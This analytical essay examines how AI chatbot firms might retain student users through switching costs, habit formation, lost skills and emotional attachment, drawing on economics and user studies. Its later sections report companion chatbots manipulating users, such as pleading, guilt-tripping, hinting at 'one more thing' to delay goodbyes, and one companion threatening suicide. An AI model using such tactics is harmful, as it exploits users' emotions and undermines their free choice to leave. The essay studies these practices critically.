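A firm does not necessarily gain by creating switching costs. In Cabral's model, a firm that adds a small switching cost can charge its own customers more, but it has to offer a lower price to attract its rival's customers, who know that leaving again will be harder. On average, the firm gains only if it values the next period's profit less than half as much as today's. A firm that bills by the month values next month's profit almost as much as this month's, so it would lose. However, the customers in Cabral's model look ahead. Students who do not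 think about leaving when they join would presumably not ask for a discount, so creating a switching cost could be profitable.

Users of a chatbot can build up several things that they would not want to lose:

| What the user has built up | Can the user take it to a rival? |
|---|---|
| Stored memory: facts and preferences that the assistant has saved | Yes, by copying text into Claude or Gemini |
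| Chat history | Yes, to Gemini, as an exported file |
| Custom instructions and project folders | Yes, but the user has to set them up again |
| Custom assistants built for particular tasks | The user has to rebuild them |
| Files in storage that comes with the plan | Yes, after moving them elsewhere |
| Knowing how to get good answers | Mostly, with some relearning |

Much of this list comes from *How to Switch from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Your Memory* by MemoryPlugin, which sells a product for carrying memories between chatbots and so has an interest in making the losses look serious. Emotional attachment can also make leaving harder, and transferring files will not remove it.

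Memory is partly a natural switching cost and partly one that firms can choose to impose. An assistant that knows which courses a student is taking gives more useful answers, and a new one has to learn this again. But the firm decides whether the student can move that information to another assistant. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts that firms with more memory of their users will gain market share over time, and that the effect will be weaker where users can transfer their history. With the user's permission, Google's Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos and past searches, but importing a student's Gemini chats would not give a rival that connection.

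Learning a new chatbot is a different kind of barrier to switching, because a user has to do it only once. A student who has learned both ChatGPT and Gemini can go back and forth between them without learning either again, so trying several chatbots early on protects students against this form of lock-in.

The cost of computing is a small obstacle to switching providers. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) describes an experiment that sent the same long history to two providers, DeepSeek and Qwen, through their paid interfaces for software developers. DeepSeek had already processed the text and cached the result. With the longest history, 200,000 tokens (pieces of words), sending it to Qwen for the first time cost about 26 times as much as continuing with DeepSeek. But sending it to DeepSeek without a cache would have cost more than sending it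 to Qwen, so the extra cost of moving came only from losing the cache. A student on a flat fee would not see that charge.

The work of switching may also disappear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will be able to handle the whole process of changing software, which will end any lock-in that comes only from the labour involved. A chatbot could presumably do the same for a student who wants to switch to it from a competitor.

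### Import tools and portability rules

Firms have already made it easier to leave their rivals. In March 2026, Google introduced tools that import memories and chat history from other chatbots into Gemini. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) presents them as a way to avoid "starting over". To transfer memories, the user pastes a prompt from Google into the old chatbot, then pastes the summary of its memories into Gemini. To transfer a full chat history, the user downloads a file from the old service and uploads it to Gemini.

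Anthropic has a similar tool for importing memories. 9to5Mac's *Free Claude users can now use memory and import context from rivals* says it is essentially a prompt to copy and paste. Anthropic's page *Switch to Claude without starting over* appeals to people who have "spent months teaching another AI how you work". Its *Import and export your memory from Claude* also explains how to take memories out of Claude.

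A firm has much more reason to help users leave its competitors than to help its own users leave. But tools for moving stored memory to another chatbot need some cooperation from the firm the user is leaving. At a minimum, its chatbot has to provide the information it has stored about the user. ChatGPT and Claude both let users download their chats. As long as firms continue to allow this, stored memory will be a fairly small switching cost for an adult who is willing to spend an hour transferring it.

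Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* limits the import tools to users aged 18 or over with a personal account, which excludes minors and anyone using a school or parent-supervised account. The tools are also unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so a British student who takes Google's free year cannot use them to transfer an old ChatGPT history. Anthropic warns that Claude may not keep imported personal details that are unrelated to work, which a user who has confided in a chatbot might miss most.

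The law could require firms to do more. The European Commission explains that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest online platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers", to give users continuous access to their data and free tools to move it. PinMeTo's *EU weighs ChatGPT as a Digital Markets Act gatekeeper* reports that the Commission confirmed on 30 July 2026 that ChatGPT had passed the law's user thresholds and could become a gatekeeper. If it did, OpenAI would have to let users take their data elsewhere, even if it came to regret doing so. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that data portability could prevent chatbot memory from shutting competitors out of the market, but finds that gatekeepers' compliance has so far been "far from perfect".

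### How easily users move

Adults, like teenagers, often use several chatbots. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adult users, four in five of whom had tried a second assistant. Only about 43% have different main assistants for different tasks, but this figure doesn't show how many of the rest are locked in. ChatGPT is the most common main assistant in every age group, including 18 to 24.

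Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that using several chatbots was even more common. Among 170 active users, 82% had used at least two in the past six months, and more than half had used three or more. They conclude that switching costs are negligible, but they recruited mostly through online technology forums, whose members enjoy trying new tools. Using two chatbots also does not prove that a person could easily give up either. For example, a student may keep two years of notes in ChatGPT and only occasionally ask Gemini a question.

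Software developers switch quickly between AI models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examines the use of models through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many of them. Use of a new model rose at once and settled within a few weeks, and the popular apps in the study all used several models. This shows that customers switch readily when it takes almost no effort, but few teenagers reach a chatbot through such a service.

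The market as a whole has also shifted. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that ChatGPT's share of users worldwide fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026 and stood at 46.4% by the end of May. Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Between February and July 2026, the share of American users who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points to 33.7%, and the share who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8 points to 18.2%, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead*.

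ChatGPT's share can fall without any users leaving, for example if most new users choose Gemini. This is at least part of what has happened, since *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all been growing. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) notes that ChatGPT still has more than a billion monthly users.

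The controversy over OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense is better evidence that some users can leave quickly when they have a reason to. After OpenAI announced the deal, the daily rate at which people uninstalled ChatGPT tripled compared with the month before, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States and Canada. But the uninstall rate may have been very low to begin with, and people who delete an app in protest are probably not the ones who depend on it most.

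On this evidence, switching costs between general-purpose assistants are modest for most adults. Cabral, Pearcy, and Arie and Grieco expect switching costs this small to lower prices or do little harm. By themselves, they also give a firm only a weak reason to expect that students who join for a free year will stay and pay. Switching costs are probably higher for a minor who cannot use the import tools, or for a student whose files, email and chats are all with one company.

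### Why dependence on chatbots in general is worth less to a firm

In the two-year example, a student who cannot write an essay without AI might be willing to pay $50 a month in the second year. The firm still cannot charge more than $16, because the rival offers the same help for $10 and switching costs $6. Reliance raises what the student would pay to have any chatbot at all, but competition prevents any one firm from charging that much.

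The firm does gain if fewer students stop using chatbots after college. Suppose reliance raises the share who stay from 70% to 80%. With a markup of $6 and a discount factor of 0.9, this is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 6 = $0.54 a month per student, or about $6.50 over the year. If students had no switching costs, competition would reduce both the markup and this gain to zero. Reliance therefore raises a firm's subscription profits only if something else ties the student to its own product. Advertising can bring in money from each visit without such a markup, but only if the student visits that firm's chatbot rather than a competitor's.

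Rivals share the benefit even more directly when a firm promotes AI beyond its own users. If OpenAI persuaded universities to build chatbots into every course, it would pay for the whole campaign, but at its present share of users, more than half of the new demand might go to other firms. Anthropic, with about a tenth of users, would have even less reason to pay for such a campaign. Each firm would do better to encourage students to rely on something that only its own product offers, such as a study notebook that already contains all their course materials.

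## Habits formed young: theory and evidence

Switching costs between general-purpose assistants seem too small to keep many students after a free year. Habit and reliance could keep students even when leaving is easy, because both make them want the product more. But a free offer pays off this way only if the dependence continues after the offer ends.

### How a habit builds up and fades

The standard economic theory of habit comes from Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). They treat a person's past use as a stock, like water in a leaking tank. Each use adds to the stock, and part of it drains away in each period. A product is addictive for someone if using more of it now leads that person to use more later. Becker and Murphy apply the idea to jogging, music and religion as well as cigarettes and cocaine. They call an addiction harmful only if a larger stock lowers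 the person's later well-being or earnings.

Suppose a student's use of a chatbot, in hours a week, depends on a stock *S* that changes once a month:

use = *a* + 0.2*S*, and next month's stock = 0.5*S* + use.

Here *a* is how much the student would use the chatbot without any habit, and half of the stock is lost each month. If *a* is 2, use settles at 3.33 hours and the stock at 6.67, because the stock then loses as much each month as the student's use adds.

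Now a free plan raises *a* to 3. Use jumps to 4.33 hours, then climbs to 5 as the stock grows to 10. When the plan ends and *a* returns to 2, use immediately drops to 4 hours. It remains above its original level because of the extra stock, which shrinks by 30% a month because 50% drains away and the use it causes puts back 20%. The habit that the free plan created therefore fades, and after six months use is within a tenth of an hour of where it started.

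A temporary offer has a permanent effect only if the habit is strong enough to sustain itself. Another student might have no interest in chatbots at first but form habits three times as strongly. This student's use is 0.6*S* − 1, limited to between 0 and 8 hours. A stock of exactly 10 stays at 10, because it loses 5 and the student's use adds 5. Below that threshold, the stock shrinks until the student stops using the chatbot, and above it, use grows to 8 hours.

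If a free plan turns the −1 into +1, seven free months raise this student's stock from zero to 9.5, and the student gradually gives up the chatbot after the offer ends. Eight free months raise it to 11.4, and use keeps rising even at full price. The length of an offer could therefore matter a great deal for such a student, and Google's 12-month offer might create a lasting habit when OpenAI's four-month offer would not.

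Becker and Murphy use such thresholds to explain how peer pressure in adolescence, or the stress of fighting in Vietnam, can leave a person permanently addicted. They also note that most veterans who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam stopped using them after they came home.

If thresholds are common, there should be few light users, because people move towards either heavy use or none. Becker and Murphy see this pattern in cigarettes and cocaine, but less so in alcohol, which many people drink without becoming addicted. Chatbots look more like alcohol so far. In Pew's survey, roughly a third of all teenagers used them less than daily. This is only weak evidence against a threshold, because some of those teenagers may be moving towards heavier use.

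### Users who do not foresee the habit

People in Becker and Murphy's model weigh the future harm of a habit along with the product's current price, and they use less of an addictive product today if they expect it to become more expensive. A student who reasoned this way would hold back during a free year, knowing that it will end. In this model, people who take up a habit have decided that it is worth having, so the government has no reason to protect them from themselves.

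Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, keep the assumption that past use affects current use but add present bias. People in their model count only part of a habit's later harm, so they may take up a habit they would have rejected in advance. Those who are unaware of this bias also overestimate how easily they will stop.

Smoking offers some evidence that young people are naive in this way. Gruber and Köszegi cite American figures showing that 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, expectations did little to predict who would quit, as 74% of those who expected to stop were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue.

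Smokers look ahead to some extent. Becker, Grossman and Murphy used cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985 to test whether smoking fell in the year before a price increase, and concluded that smoking was addictive in the way the rational model predicts. Gruber and Köszegi object that smokers could hardly have known about most of these increases, since states had passed only 8 of 160 tax changes a full year ahead. They looked at the months between when a tax was passed and when it took effect, using birth records that included mothers' answers about smoking. Smoking fell during those months, which rules out complete short-sightedness but fits the model with present bias as well as it fits the rational model.

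The young may be more short-sighted than adults. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that younger people behaved "much more myopically" than older ones. Becker and Murphy, however, note that after the US government's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking, the smoking rate among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third in 11 years, although smoking-related illnesses were decades away for them. But some of those men may have stopped because their parents or friends disapproved.

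Present bias strengthens the case for protecting the young in particular. Gruber and Köszegi argue that if smoking at one age leads to smoking at later ages, strict rules for the young can partly make up for adult rules that are too weak. The same reasoning would apply to chatbots if early use led to harmful later use.

### Pricing a habit

A firm that charges for each hour of use has a reason to sell the first hours cheaply. In the first example, an extra hour now leads to 0.2 extra hours next month, 0.14 the month after and so on, about 0.67 in total. If the firm earns $1 on each later hour, it can afford to lose up to 67 cents on the extra hour now, or slightly less after discounting. It would charge new users little and raise the price as their habits grew. But it would not raise the price as far as a firm that ignored the future, because a high price also weakens the habit.

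A student discount fits this strategy well because it offers newcomers a low price without lowering the price for adults who already have the habit. However, most chatbot plans charge a flat fee, so an extra hour of use costs the firm money and brings in none. The firm therefore profits from the habit only if it makes the student renew. The best time to ask the student to renew is as soon as the free period ends, since in the example most of the extra habit is gone a few months later.

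Users who look ahead make this strategy less profitable, because they hold back when they expect a price increase. The firm could reassure them by promising a low price for years, but it would then give up part of what it hoped to earn. Naive users don't anticipate the increase, so the firm can attract them without making that promise.

### Firms that choose how addictive to be

Becker and Murphy take the strength of the habit as given, whereas Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, let firms choose it. In their model, a more addictive service is worse to join, but once people join, each additional hour is more tempting. Users join as many free services as they like, and each firm earns money from the time they spend on its service.

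One of their examples shows why competition can make services more addictive. A user who spends *a* hours on a service with addictiveness *d* gets a benefit of

1 − e^(−(*a* − *d*)),

and every hour costs the user 0.5. Addictiveness works like a debt of hours, since the user must spend *d* hours just to reach a benefit of zero. If *d* is zero, a user of a single service would choose to spend about 0.69 hours on it. Suppose the user has only 0.6 hours to spare. A monopolist gets all of this time anyway, so it has nothing to gain from making its service addictive.

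With two firms, each can gain time at the other's expense, so both raise *d* to about 0.07 and end up with 0.3 hours each. Neither gains from being addictive, and the user's net benefit is about 0.11, compared with 0.15 under the monopolist.

When users have plenty of time, competition tends to help them. A monopolist in this situation makes its service so addictive that users are barely willing to join. A firm with a rival has to show more restraint, because users can spend their time on the rival's service instead.

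*Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an example of a similar race. When Instagram's competitors start serving more addictive content, Instagram's most profitable response is to become more addictive too.

More encouragingly, firms in Ichihashi and Kim's model choose zero addictiveness if they earn money only from a flat price, since extra hours bring in nothing and they can charge more for a better service. But users in the model pay only once. A student who pays by the month decides each month whether to renew, and a habit formed in October could make the student more willing to pay in November. Flat fees therefore weaken the incentive to make a service addictive but don't necessarily remove it.

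The model also assumes that users see how addictive a service is before they join. Only that knowledge restrains a monopolist, so the restraint would not protect a student who fails to notice that a service is addictive or expects to resist it. Ichihashi and Kim find that time limits make services less addictive only when they apply to everyone, because a firm chooses its design for all its users and would not change it for one person's limit.

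### Brands and cigarettes

Some early brand preferences last for decades. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied the grocery purchases of about 38,000 American households, including many people who had moved between states. The most popular brands differ between regions. Movers could find the same products at the same prices as their new neighbours, so any remaining difference in what they bought had to come from their past.

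On average, people who moved between states closed about 60% of the gap between the buying patterns of their old and new states soon after they arrived. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close. This is a mild form of dependence on particular brands, since switching brands of a product like ketchup isn't painful.

If chatbots worked the same way, a student who used Gemini at college might still prefer it at 40. But ketchup tastes much the same for decades, while a new model can make last year's best chatbot look poor within months. Differences in quality are also easier to notice in chatbots, because they can get answers wrong. And the movers had often used their old brands for many years, whereas a free plan lasts one year.

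Studies of smoking provide evidence on whether teenage use causes adult use. Comparing adults who smoked as teenagers with those who did not cannot settle this, because whatever led a person to smoke at 16 may also lead them to smoke at 30. Friedson, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exposure to cigarette taxes as a teenager and the persistence of smoking into adulthood*, therefore used the cigarette taxes that Americans had faced at ages 14 to 17. A high tax discourages some teenagers from smoking for reasons unrelated to their character. If people who faced high taxes as teenagers are also less likely to smoke as adults, teenage smoking is probably one cause of adult smoking. In an earlier version of the study (2021), they found five or six fewer adult smokers for every 10 teenagers whom taxes deterred.

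A companion paper, *Cigarette Taxes, Smoking, and Health in the Long-Run* (Friedson, Li and colleagues, 2021), associates a one-dollar higher cigarette tax during the teenage years with 8% fewer adult smokers and 6% lower mortality.

Other estimates suggest that more of the effect fades. Gruber and Zinman expected only 25% to 50% of the rise in youth smoking in the 1990s to persist into adulthood. Because nicotine is addictive, it would be surprising if a free year of Gemini had a stronger effect on adult habits than teenage smoking.

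The teenage years may not be special for forming habits either. *The Long-Term Impacts of Cigarette Taxes on Smoking*, which covers people born over six decades, finds that a tax increase at any age reduces smoking in the long run. If chatbot habits are similar, a firm could turn 35-year-olds into lasting users as well as 19-year-olds, and would start with students because they are easier to recruit.

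Cigarette taxes raise the price of every brand, so these studies show lasting dependence on cigarettes in general, but not whether teenagers stayed with the company whose cigarettes they smoked first.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Social media is a closer comparison. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment that recorded the time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This is the reverse of a free offer, but it tests the same theory. If past use creates a habit, people who cut their use should continue to use the apps less after the payments stop.

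The group kept using the apps less after the payments ended, but the effect shrank quickly. They used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the others while the payments lasted, 19 minutes less in the next three weeks and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues' model of these results implies that a change in the habit shrinks by about 36% every three weeks, so less than a fifth of it remains after 12 weeks. In the first example above, more than a third remains after 12 weeks, and even that habit is too weak to have a threshold.

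A minority of people could still have a threshold past which the habit never fades. The model could not detect them because it assumes that the habit works the same way for everyone and fades at a constant rate. Three weeks is also much shorter than a free year, though in this model a longer offer would leave a larger habit that fades at the same rate.

The participants understood that habits form, and they predicted quite accurately that they would use the apps less after the payments ended. But when they learned about the payments three weeks in advance, they cut back beforehand only about 12% as much as fully forward-looking people would have. A student might likewise know that a free year of a chatbot will create a habit and still not limit their use.

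A second part of the experiment measured self-control. Some participants could set daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day and were usually hard to override. Most set limits without being paid to, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks. People without self-control problems would have no reason to pay for such limits.

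Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of the time their participants spent on these apps. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief about the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. A firm could therefore gain a lot from a small group of users even if most had only a weak habit.

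However, participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%. The effects were similar for people under 30, so the experiment does not support the idea that young adults form stronger digital habits. Allcott and colleagues speculate that minors may be more susceptible, but the experiment included nobody under 18.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to chatbots. People often open social media because their friends are there or because a notification has arrived, while many students open a chatbot because an essay is due. Those students may stop using it when their coursework ends. A chatbot that people turn to when they are bored or lonely is probably more like social media.

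The experiment also provides little evidence about loyalty to a single product, because the payments covered six kinds of app together. When participants set limits, they spent about half of the time they saved on other phone apps. Their habit was therefore partly one of using their phones, rather than Instagram in particular.

### Skills lost or never learned

Reliance might last longer than habit, because someone who never learned a skill still lacks it when the free plan ends. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which divided nearly a thousand mathematics students at a Turkish high school into three groups. During practice sessions, one group had only their books and notes, another also had a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT, and the third had a tutoring version that used advice from teachers to give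 hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower on the exam than students who never had AI. The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less. Their reliance is a good example of naivety, because students who don't notice a loss have no reason to avoid it.

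The difference between the two chatbots also matters for the fourth premise, that design can increase dependence. Both used the same model, GPT-4, so a firm can reduce this kind of reliance through design, as the study modes in current assistants are meant to do. Students may still prefer the version that just gives them the answer.

A more recent trial found a similar loss among adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's research programme, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it, and were not significantly faster. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who let it write the code.

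In both trials, people failed to learn something new. There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have, but one example comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

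None of these studies shows that losing skills led people to use AI more. This is plausible, since a student who is worse at algebra has more to gain from using a chatbot on the next assignment. If it happens, reliance could produce the threshold that ordinary habit seems to lack. In the first example, the extra stock shrinks because half of it disappears each month and new use adds back only a fifth of it. If the stock instead consists of missing skills, and the student recovers only 10% of them each month while new use still adds a fifth, the student falls further behind every month and reliance keeps growing after the free plan ends.

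Whether this happens depends on how quickly people catch up once they work unaided. The Turkish students sat their exams right after practising, and the developers took their quiz right after finishing their tasks, so the results do not show whether the gap would have lasted a month or a year. Schools also make students catch up to some extent by holding exams without AI and teaching many topics more than once.

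A missing skill also makes a person dependent only as long as they need that skill. A graduate who never learned to write a literature essay may never have to write another, and would then have no reason to pay $20 a month for help. People who lack skills they need at work, such as programming or writing reports, are more likely to remain customers for years. But the Turkish students who missed out on algebra could have taken their next equation to any good chatbot, so they had come to rely on AI in general rather than on OpenAI's model.

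## Emotional attachment as a way to keep users

Attachment could keep a user on one product more effectively than reliance does, because a teenager's favorite character may be available on only one app. If attached users stay longer, that supports the third premise, that dependence makes users stay. The fourth premise gains support if firms can strengthen attachment by changing their products. Whether attachment harms or helps users is a separate question.

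### How companion apps encourage a bond

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 they signed up for each app, tried the free version, bought a subscription and went through the steps to cancel it. They recorded the screen throughout and noted features that made the character seem human or steered the user towards something that benefited the company.

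*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared parts of their chats. Six of the 16 had formed the relationship with a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude.

A companion app usually begins with a character that seems to have feelings. More than a third of the 171 notes that Rauh and colleagues made about humanlike design concerned emotions, desires or other inner states. Replika's character has a diary of what it supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Paradot's characters have jobs and home cities. The characters on all five apps tended to claim a connection with the user very soon after the first exchange.

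The app then gets users to talk about themselves. The chatbots in Chen and Hiniker's study ended nearly every message with a question, even when the conversation had reached a natural end. Some also confided in users. When one 20-year-old complained that his family did not understand his autism, his companion claimed to have had the same trouble with its own family, and the man thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

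The things users confide have more effect if the chatbot mentions them later. A 23-year-old woman felt that her companion cared about her because it mentioned small details she had told it days before. Memory can also help sell subscriptions. Paradot showed the researchers a message saying that their character was forming memories, but when they tried to view the memories, they first saw an offer to upgrade.

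When users are away, the apps try to bring them back. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users a little in-app currency each day they open the app. All three also assign the relationship a level, which rises as the user does certain things and unlocks features such as greater "intimacy". Users can buy presents for some characters, and Replika's character reacts happily when they do. Quarrels can also bring in money. The woman whose companion remembered small details said arguing with it quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay to make up.

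Finally, the chatbot may object when the user wants to leave for good. Rauh and colleagues told each character they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them to stay, and those on Linky and Replika asked why. Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression.

These observations show that the features exist, but not how well they work. Some of the features are also common in mobile games, and the researchers did not always agree on when ordinary marketing became manipulation. They tested each app only as a new user and sent each character a single message about cancelling, so other users may get different replies.

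It is also hard to tell which behaviour a company intended. In the most disturbing case in Chen and Hiniker's study, a Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to end their relationship. Another user had created the companion and based it on a mentally ill character from a book. Character.AI could have prevented the threat, but it did not necessarily design the chatbot to make threats. The woman ended the relationship anyway and is now afraid to try another.

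*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* quotes the message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to users about to delete their accounts. It warned them that they would lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". This message is better evidence of the company's intent than a chatbot's replies, because it was fixed text that someone at the company presumably approved.

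### Replies that delay a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured what happens when a user says goodbye. They first checked how often users say goodbye instead of just closing the app. Users did so in about 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and 12% of nearly 21,000 with Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing, and more often in longer conversations. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and respond before they do.

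The researchers then tested Flourish and five popular companion apps. An AI model played the user in 200 short conversations with each app, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's summary calls these "real farewells", but the researchers had scripted them. On the five popular apps, 37.4% of the replies used some form of emotional manipulation. The rate was almost 60% for PolyBuzz and Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, whose owner is a public benefit corporation.

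The most common kind of these replies, about a third, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth, or 8% of all the replies on the five apps, implied that the character would suffer if the user left.

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. They then sent a farewell and received one of six replies, chosen at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other adults read a farewell and an imaginary companion app's reply to it, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

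| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

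All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, and De Freitas and colleagues describe its effect as a 14-fold increase in messages. The multiple is so large partly because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral reply. People who got the hint sent about three more messages and stayed less than a minute and a half longer.

Part of that gain is unsurprising, because users who want to know what the "one more thing" is have to ask. The experiment did not test replies that invite an answer without manipulation, such as a friendly question about the user's plans for the evening, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from manipulation rather than from simply inviting an answer.

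Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to send more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, but not to stay longer, presumably because they told the chatbot off and left. Guilt explained none of the effects, which is unsurprising because participants had used an unfamiliar chatbot for only 15 minutes. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had written back. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in more than two-fifths, the participant answered politely.

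In another experiment, with 1,160 adults, the hint worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on attachment. This gives the fourth premise only limited support, because a firm can design a conversation to last longer without strengthening the user's bond.

A firm that wants users to stay for months has good reason to avoid the cruder tactics. Pleading raised people's stated wish to leave by 24 points, and pretending to use force raised it by 28. The hint did not raise it at all, so a cynical firm would choose that. But these ratings came from people who had only read about an imaginary app, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might find a plea touching.

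### A month with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The best evidence that design can increase attachment comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers identified a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama model that made its replies more relationship-seeking. Such replies express emotions, mention supposed life experiences and show an interest in getting closer to the user. The researchers created five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to extremely warm, by adding or subtracting different amounts of this pattern.

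The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a chatbot. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or politics, and gave only some of the chatbots access to earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

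The warm versions increased attachment. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who talked to them reported about 6 points more sadness about their conversations ending than those who talked to the cold versions. They also felt about 10 points more connected and understood. By the end, their wish to seek AI companionship was about 6 points higher. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

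Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm version and weaker with the warmest, perhaps because too much warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway between Llama's normal manner and the version with the strongest effect. An ordinary assistant could therefore create more attachment by becoming somewhat warmer, without resembling a companion app.

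Talking about personal matters also made people about 9 points more inclined to save up problems for the chatbot and act on its advice, and the gap grew during the month. Companion apps that encourage users to confide in them may therefore strengthen users' attachment as well as collect information.

Memory mattered much less than Chen and Hiniker's interviewees believed. Participants in the trial easily noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but this had little effect on their attachment. Memory may take longer than four weeks to matter. People may also mistake an effect of warmth for an effect of memory, since even participants whose chatbot remembered nothing thought it knew them better if it was warm.

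Attachment grew while enjoyment faded. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth, only 4 points more. Over the month, 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination as a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person showed it for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal.

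As enjoyment fades and attachment grows, people have reasons both to leave and to stay. The trial cannot show which is stronger, because all participants had agreed to take part for a month. Its questions were also about AI companionship in general, so a participant who wanted more of it might have looked for it on any app.

### Do attached users stay?

The third premise needs evidence that attached users stay with a product longer than they otherwise would. The most direct test would randomly give some users of a real app a warmer version and compare how long each group keeps using it. Companies can run such tests, but the trials and interviews discussed here did not include one.

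In their paper's summary, De Freitas and colleagues write that many companion apps have sessions as long as those on gaming platforms but also "high long-run churn", meaning that many users leave over time. This counts against the idea that manipulating users with guilt and pleading builds lasting loyalty. The evidence is not conclusive, because the paper gives no churn figures and even more people might leave without the manipulation.

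High churn can also hide a small group of very loyal and profitable users. Suppose that 100 people subscribe to a companion app. Ninety are casual users, half of whom leave each month, so they stay for two months on average and pay for 180 months in total. The other ten are attached. Only 5% of them leave each month, so they stay for 20 months on average and pay for 200 months in total. Although nearly half of the subscribers leave within a month, the attached tenth provides more than half of the revenue.

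In this example, pleading with users could be profitable even if most of them disliked it. If pleading raised the casual users' monthly churn from 50% to 60%, the firm would lose 30 months of fees. It would recover them if the ten attached users stayed for an average of 23 months instead of 20.

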